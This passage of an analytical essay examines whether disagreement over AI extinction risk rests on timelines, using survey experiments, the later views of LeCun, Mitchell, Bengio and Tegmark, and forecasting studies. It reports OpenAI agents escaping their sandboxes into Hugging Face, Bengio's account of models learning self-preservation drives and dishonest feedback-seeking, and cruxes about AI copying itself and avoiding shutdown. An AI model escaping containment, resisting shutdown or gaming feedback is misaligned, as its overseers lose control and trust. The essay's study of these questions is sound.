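An experiment can isolate the effect of a predicted date by giving different dates to otherwise similar people. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did this with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three groups that read that experts predicted "transformative AI" could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Each of the three groups was given a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their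 own and other people's jobs, rated how worried they were, and said whether they supported policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried or more supportive of those policies, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups, reading a forecast raised concern about technological unemployment but didn't change policy preferences. When they analyzed the groups separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss. They suggested in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) that people may have found a distant date more believable than an imminent one.

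This counts against the idea that an audience's concern depends only on how soon it hears AI will arrive. If the same is true of extinction, Mitchell and LeCun would have gained little just by making AI seem further away, and Tegmark would have gained little by mentioning how soon other people expected it. But job loss is familiar and most people can picture it happening to them, while extinction isn't familiar or personal in the same way. A short text from unnamed experts also influences people much less than an evening of watching two Turing Award winners disagree.

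The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect the size of the Munk swing. If its four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. For a yes-or-no question with support near two thirds, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is about 2.7 points, so a true effect of three points would usually go undetected.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested Mitchell's claim about distraction more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in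 the two experiments that measured this. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than existential risks throughout. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious the immediate harms would be did drop by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it.

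So Mitchell was probably wrong about how such warnings affect individual readers, but she may still have been right about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result leaves open whether existential risk crowds out other concerns in funding and regulation. Her argument can also have won votes even if it was mistaken. Hoes and Gilardi measured the effects of reading about extinction, not of hearing a scientist call such talk a distraction, as the Toronto audience did.

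Agreement with a motion is also weak evidence of how much people care about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them across all demographic groups, while jobs and children were the strongest. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, and the paper recommends a campaign strategy. Its result is compatible with two thirds of an audience voting that AI threatens humanity and few doing anything about it afterwards.

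Of these groups, the Harvard audience most resembles people who buy tickets for a debate on AI. However, Soares, who co-wrote the study, was also the speaker, and nobody argued the opposite case at length. Kestin and Soares found that the effect depended heavily on what people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. A three-point swing in Toronto could therefore be the average of newcomers and experts moving in opposite directions, perhaps for different reasons.

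## Whether the dispute shrank as timelines shortened

The years since 2023 offer a rough test of how much timing mattered. Sceptics who came to expect human-level AI sooner should have become more worried if the dispute was mainly about timing, but stayed about as calm if they doubted the risk mechanisms. Bengio provides a version of the reverse test, because his view of the mechanisms changed while his timelines stayed roughly the same.

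### LeCun and his bet against LLMs

LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. A world model learns how its surroundings behave, so that a system can predict the results of an action before taking it. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun still thought LLMs were a dead end.

LeCun was no more worried than he had been in Toronto. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quoted him in October as not worried "at all" that AI would wipe out humanity. Later that month, at an event in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to a Korean news article by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said current AI wasn't smart enough to control people. He expected AI to advance gradually in many fields, so that no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule humanity.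 He thought developing AI with suitable safety standards was safer than building jets.

LeCun's point about current AI depends on timing, since later systems may be smart enough. His point about gradual progress is about takeoff speed, and he had relied on it in 2023 too. The article gives no year for human-level AI, so readers can't tell from it whether his timeline has shortened. He said existing systems mostly reproduce knowledge that people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. If his disagreement rested mainly on timing, an exception that large might have worried him a little. His apparent lack of worry is only weak evidence that it rests on something else, because someone can grant AI those two fields and still think human-level AI is far away.

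His bet that autoregressive LLMs would disappear within five years runs until mid-2028, and with about a year and a half left, he is losing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes LLM-based agents completing software projects that would take people months or years, provided the results are easy to check. METR, a research group that tests AI, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human. In May 2026 a preview of Mythos, an Anthropic model, reached three hours and six minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The best figure in April had been an hour and a half.

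These results also undermine his argument about accumulating errors. Suppose a three-hour task takes a model 100,000 words or pieces of words. If it never recovered from an error, an 80% success rate would require

(1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.8,

which makes *e*, the chance of an error at each step, about 1 in 450,000. It's much more likely that the models make plenty of mistakes and correct them.

Companies now train LLMs much more by trial and error than they did in 2023, teaching them to reason before answering and to use software. LeCun could argue that the LLMs of 2023 are therefore already gone, but today's models still start by learning to predict text, and he still calls them LLMs when he dismisses them. He could yet be proved right if something replaces them by mid-2028.

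Losing the bet ought to matter to him, because his confidence in 2023 depended on a safer design replacing LLMs. In Seoul he said developers could fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. That is a more relaxed view of LLMs, though stopping a chatbot from giving such answers is easier than controlling an agent that acts on its own.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and he blamed the sandboxes, the closed-off environments meant to contain them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". His explanation may be right, but it counts against his 2023 claim that people wouldn't build unsafe AI, because it implies that a leading company ran powerful agents without containing them properly.

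The break-in also shows why the years since 2023 are a rough test. It was evidence both that AI had become more capable and that companies had trouble controlling it, so anyone who became more worried afterwards could have changed their mind about the date, the mechanism or both.

### Mitchell since her debate with Russell

Mitchell debated Stuart Russell for the Munk series in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release. She made the same argument about common sense in Toronto in 2023, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 hadn't changed her conclusion.

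Mitchell was still sceptical when Riley (2026) interviewed her in March 2026 in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*. She thought a system needed something like a world model to cope with new situations, and that LLMs didn't yet have that capacity. She was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thought having one makes learning more efficient. She had put more weight on learning by acting in the world in Toronto, so she may have softened slightly. She mentioned timelines among the many things AI researchers disagreed about, and said the disagreement showed how uncertain things were.

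Mitchell thought science fiction had primed people to take extreme scenarios too seriously. She objected to famous researchers describing AI as devious or scheming, and to politicians making policy on that basis. But she also said many old fears about AI had come true, citing the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's worry in the 1960s and 1970s that people would trust machines too much and give up control to them in very harmful ways.

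That worry overlaps with Tegmark's third route, in which people gradually hand over their power to AI. The two differ in scale and permanence, and she might well think that people could take control back. The overlap suggests that she and Tegmark were closer on this mechanism than their votes in Toronto implied.

Mitchell's case depended on timing more than the other three speakers' did, so she would be the best test of whether the dispute shrank if she had moved to a much shorter timeline. Nothing she told Riley suggests that she had. The interview took place four months before the Hugging Face break-in.

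### Bengio's new optimism and Tegmark's campaign

Bengio's timeline has barely changed. In January 2026 he said AI might perform most human tasks within five years, or later if it hit unseen limits (Business Today, *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?*, 2026). Five years would be early 2031, which is within his 2023 range. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported a similar warning that extinction could come within ten years.

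Bengio's view of the danger changed much more. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reported in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had been desperate, with no idea how anyone could fix the problem. By January he was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, using a design he called Scientist AI, which he was developing at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025.

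Bengio explained the Scientist AI design in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. An ordinary LLM learns to imitate what people write, and its developers then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio thinks imitation can give a model human drives such as self-preservation, while the rewards teach it to get good feedback, honestly or not. A Scientist AI would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would separate established facts, such as mathematical proofs and measurements, from things people have merely said. If many people say the Earth is flat, the model should conclude that they hold a false belief.

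Such a model would have no goals of its own, just as a weather model has no goal of making it rain. A company could first use it to estimate the chance that another AI agent's next action would do harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. Bengio believed developers could later turn the model into an agent with the same guarantees.

He told Wiblin that he now thought people were probably more likely to use AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship than to lose control of it by accident, because he could see a way to prevent the accident. His ranking of the risk mechanisms had changed while his timelines had barely moved, which is the clearest sign among the four speakers that beliefs about mechanisms can change how worried a person is even when timelines stay the same.

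Bengio's optimism was open to question because, as in 2023, he was judging the prospects of his own research programme, and he had not yet published the mathematics. Critics thought companies might build dangerous systems before his was ready. He hoped to finish in time, so the pace of safety work relative to AI's abilities still mattered to him. A later date for superhuman AI would help only if the safety work got further in the meantime.

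Bengio had moved closer to LeCun in one respect, since both now believed a different design could make powerful AI safe. They still disagreed about whether companies would use it. Bengio thought competition pushed companies and countries to cut corners on safety, even when the people in charge shared his concerns.

Bengio continued to warn the public about AI. In September 2026 he said that humanity was "losing control" of it, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). The next day, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million (US$216 million). That same month, Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that misbehaviour could become more severe as AI became more capable, unless developers changed how they trained it. These warnings don't contradict his optimism in January, because they were about the systems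 that companies were building, while his optimism was about a design that no company had adopted.

Bengio also told Wiblin more about why he had once dismissed the danger. He had been "hiding behind the belief" that it lay far in the future, because he was working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. After ChatGPT, thinking about his children's future made it impossible for him to ignore the danger. On this account, the long timeline was partly an excuse. Losing it was decisive in changing what he did, although the long timeline wasn't the only reason he had been calm.

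Tegmark's campaigning fits the view that his case never depended much on dates. The Future of Life Institute became one of LawZero's funders, as Goldman noted. In October 2025 it also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Those conditions would apply equally whether superintelligence was expected in 2027 or 2100.

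### What studies of expert disagreement found

Four people are too few to generalize from, and any of them could lose a good deal by publicly changing their mind. LeCun's company is based on the view that LLMs are a dead end, and Bengio's funders support him because they take the danger seriously. Bengio blamed his earlier complacency on wanting to feel good about his work. Wiblin pointed out that critics explain concern about AI the same way, as a wish to believe that safety work is important. Studies of larger groups depend less on any one person's reputation.

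The most relevant study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It took place in April and May 2023, just before the Toronto debate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises how 22 people spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and by video. The full report is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The figures below are medians, except those in the first row.

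| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outthinks people in over 95% of economically relevant domains, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
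| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups gave almost the same odds that powerful AI would arrive this century. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's final risk by its odds of arrival gives the risk once the AI exists. This is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics, a ratio of roughly 170. The ratio was about the same before dividing, so differences in the odds of arrival by 2100 explain essentially none of the gap. The groups could still have expected powerful AI in different years within the century, which would leave different amounts of time for a catastrophe to happen.

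Participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. Answering one of the best questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Neither progress in many AI capabilities nor AI's near-term economic effects turned out to be a strong crux. If these people are typical, rapid progress since 2023 shouldn't have brought the two sides much closer by itself.

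The sceptics thought they would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Hugging Face break-in is related evidence, but LeCun's response shows that a sceptic can easily blame such an incident on bad engineering.

The groups did disagree about when AI would displace people as the main force in the world. Their dates were 405 years apart, and the Forecasting Research Institute listed the arrival of AI far beyond human ability among the main sources of disagreement. Over a thousand years, their estimates of severe harm were only ten percentage points apart. The sceptics thought AI could go badly wrong, but they expected the harm much later and doubted that an AI could easily kill everyone. Agreement was also easier on the thousand-year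 question because it covered large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction.

The concerned participants came through referrals from the effective altruism movement and from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the organisers chose both groups because they disagreed strongly. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence of what experts in general think. But lack of effort or understanding probably doesn't explain why the groups failed to converge, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

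More recent surveys cover more people but separate timing from danger less clearly. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100. The median year if that happened was 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by then. Superforecasters gave the same chance of AGI this century and a slightly earlier median year, 2047.

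Superforecasters were also more hopeful. About 70% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts, so earlier dates didn't go with greater worry here. But the dates differed by only three years, and a person can expect AI to do good overall while still giving extinction a worrying probability.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI and found two clusters of beliefs. One group saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which people could switch off if it misbehaved. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters mainly concerned how AI might or might not become dangerous, but they also involved timing. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth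 worrying about", and this belief correlated strongly with the other beliefs.

A correlation can't show which belief came first. Someone may be calm because AGI seems distant, or may ignore short timelines because AI seems harmless. But 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with this and also thought AGI was too far away to worry about, so holding the second view didn't always mean dismissing the danger. People in industry were slightly less likely than academics to think AGI was too distant to worry about, yet more likely to think the risks were overstated. Both differences are weak evidence, because only about 18 respondents worked in industry and only 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

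Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts, such as self-preservation as a subgoal. This lack of knowledge may explain some disagreement among AI researchers in general. It explains less of the disagreement at the Munk Debate, because LeCun had already argued about self-preservation as a subgoal with Russell and Bengio in 2019.

Short timelines and high estimates of risk often occur together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters in which half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Their combination of views is common in the AI safety community, and they may have picked up both beliefs from the same colleagues.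 In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both sceptics and concerned participants was whether their own peers changed their minds.
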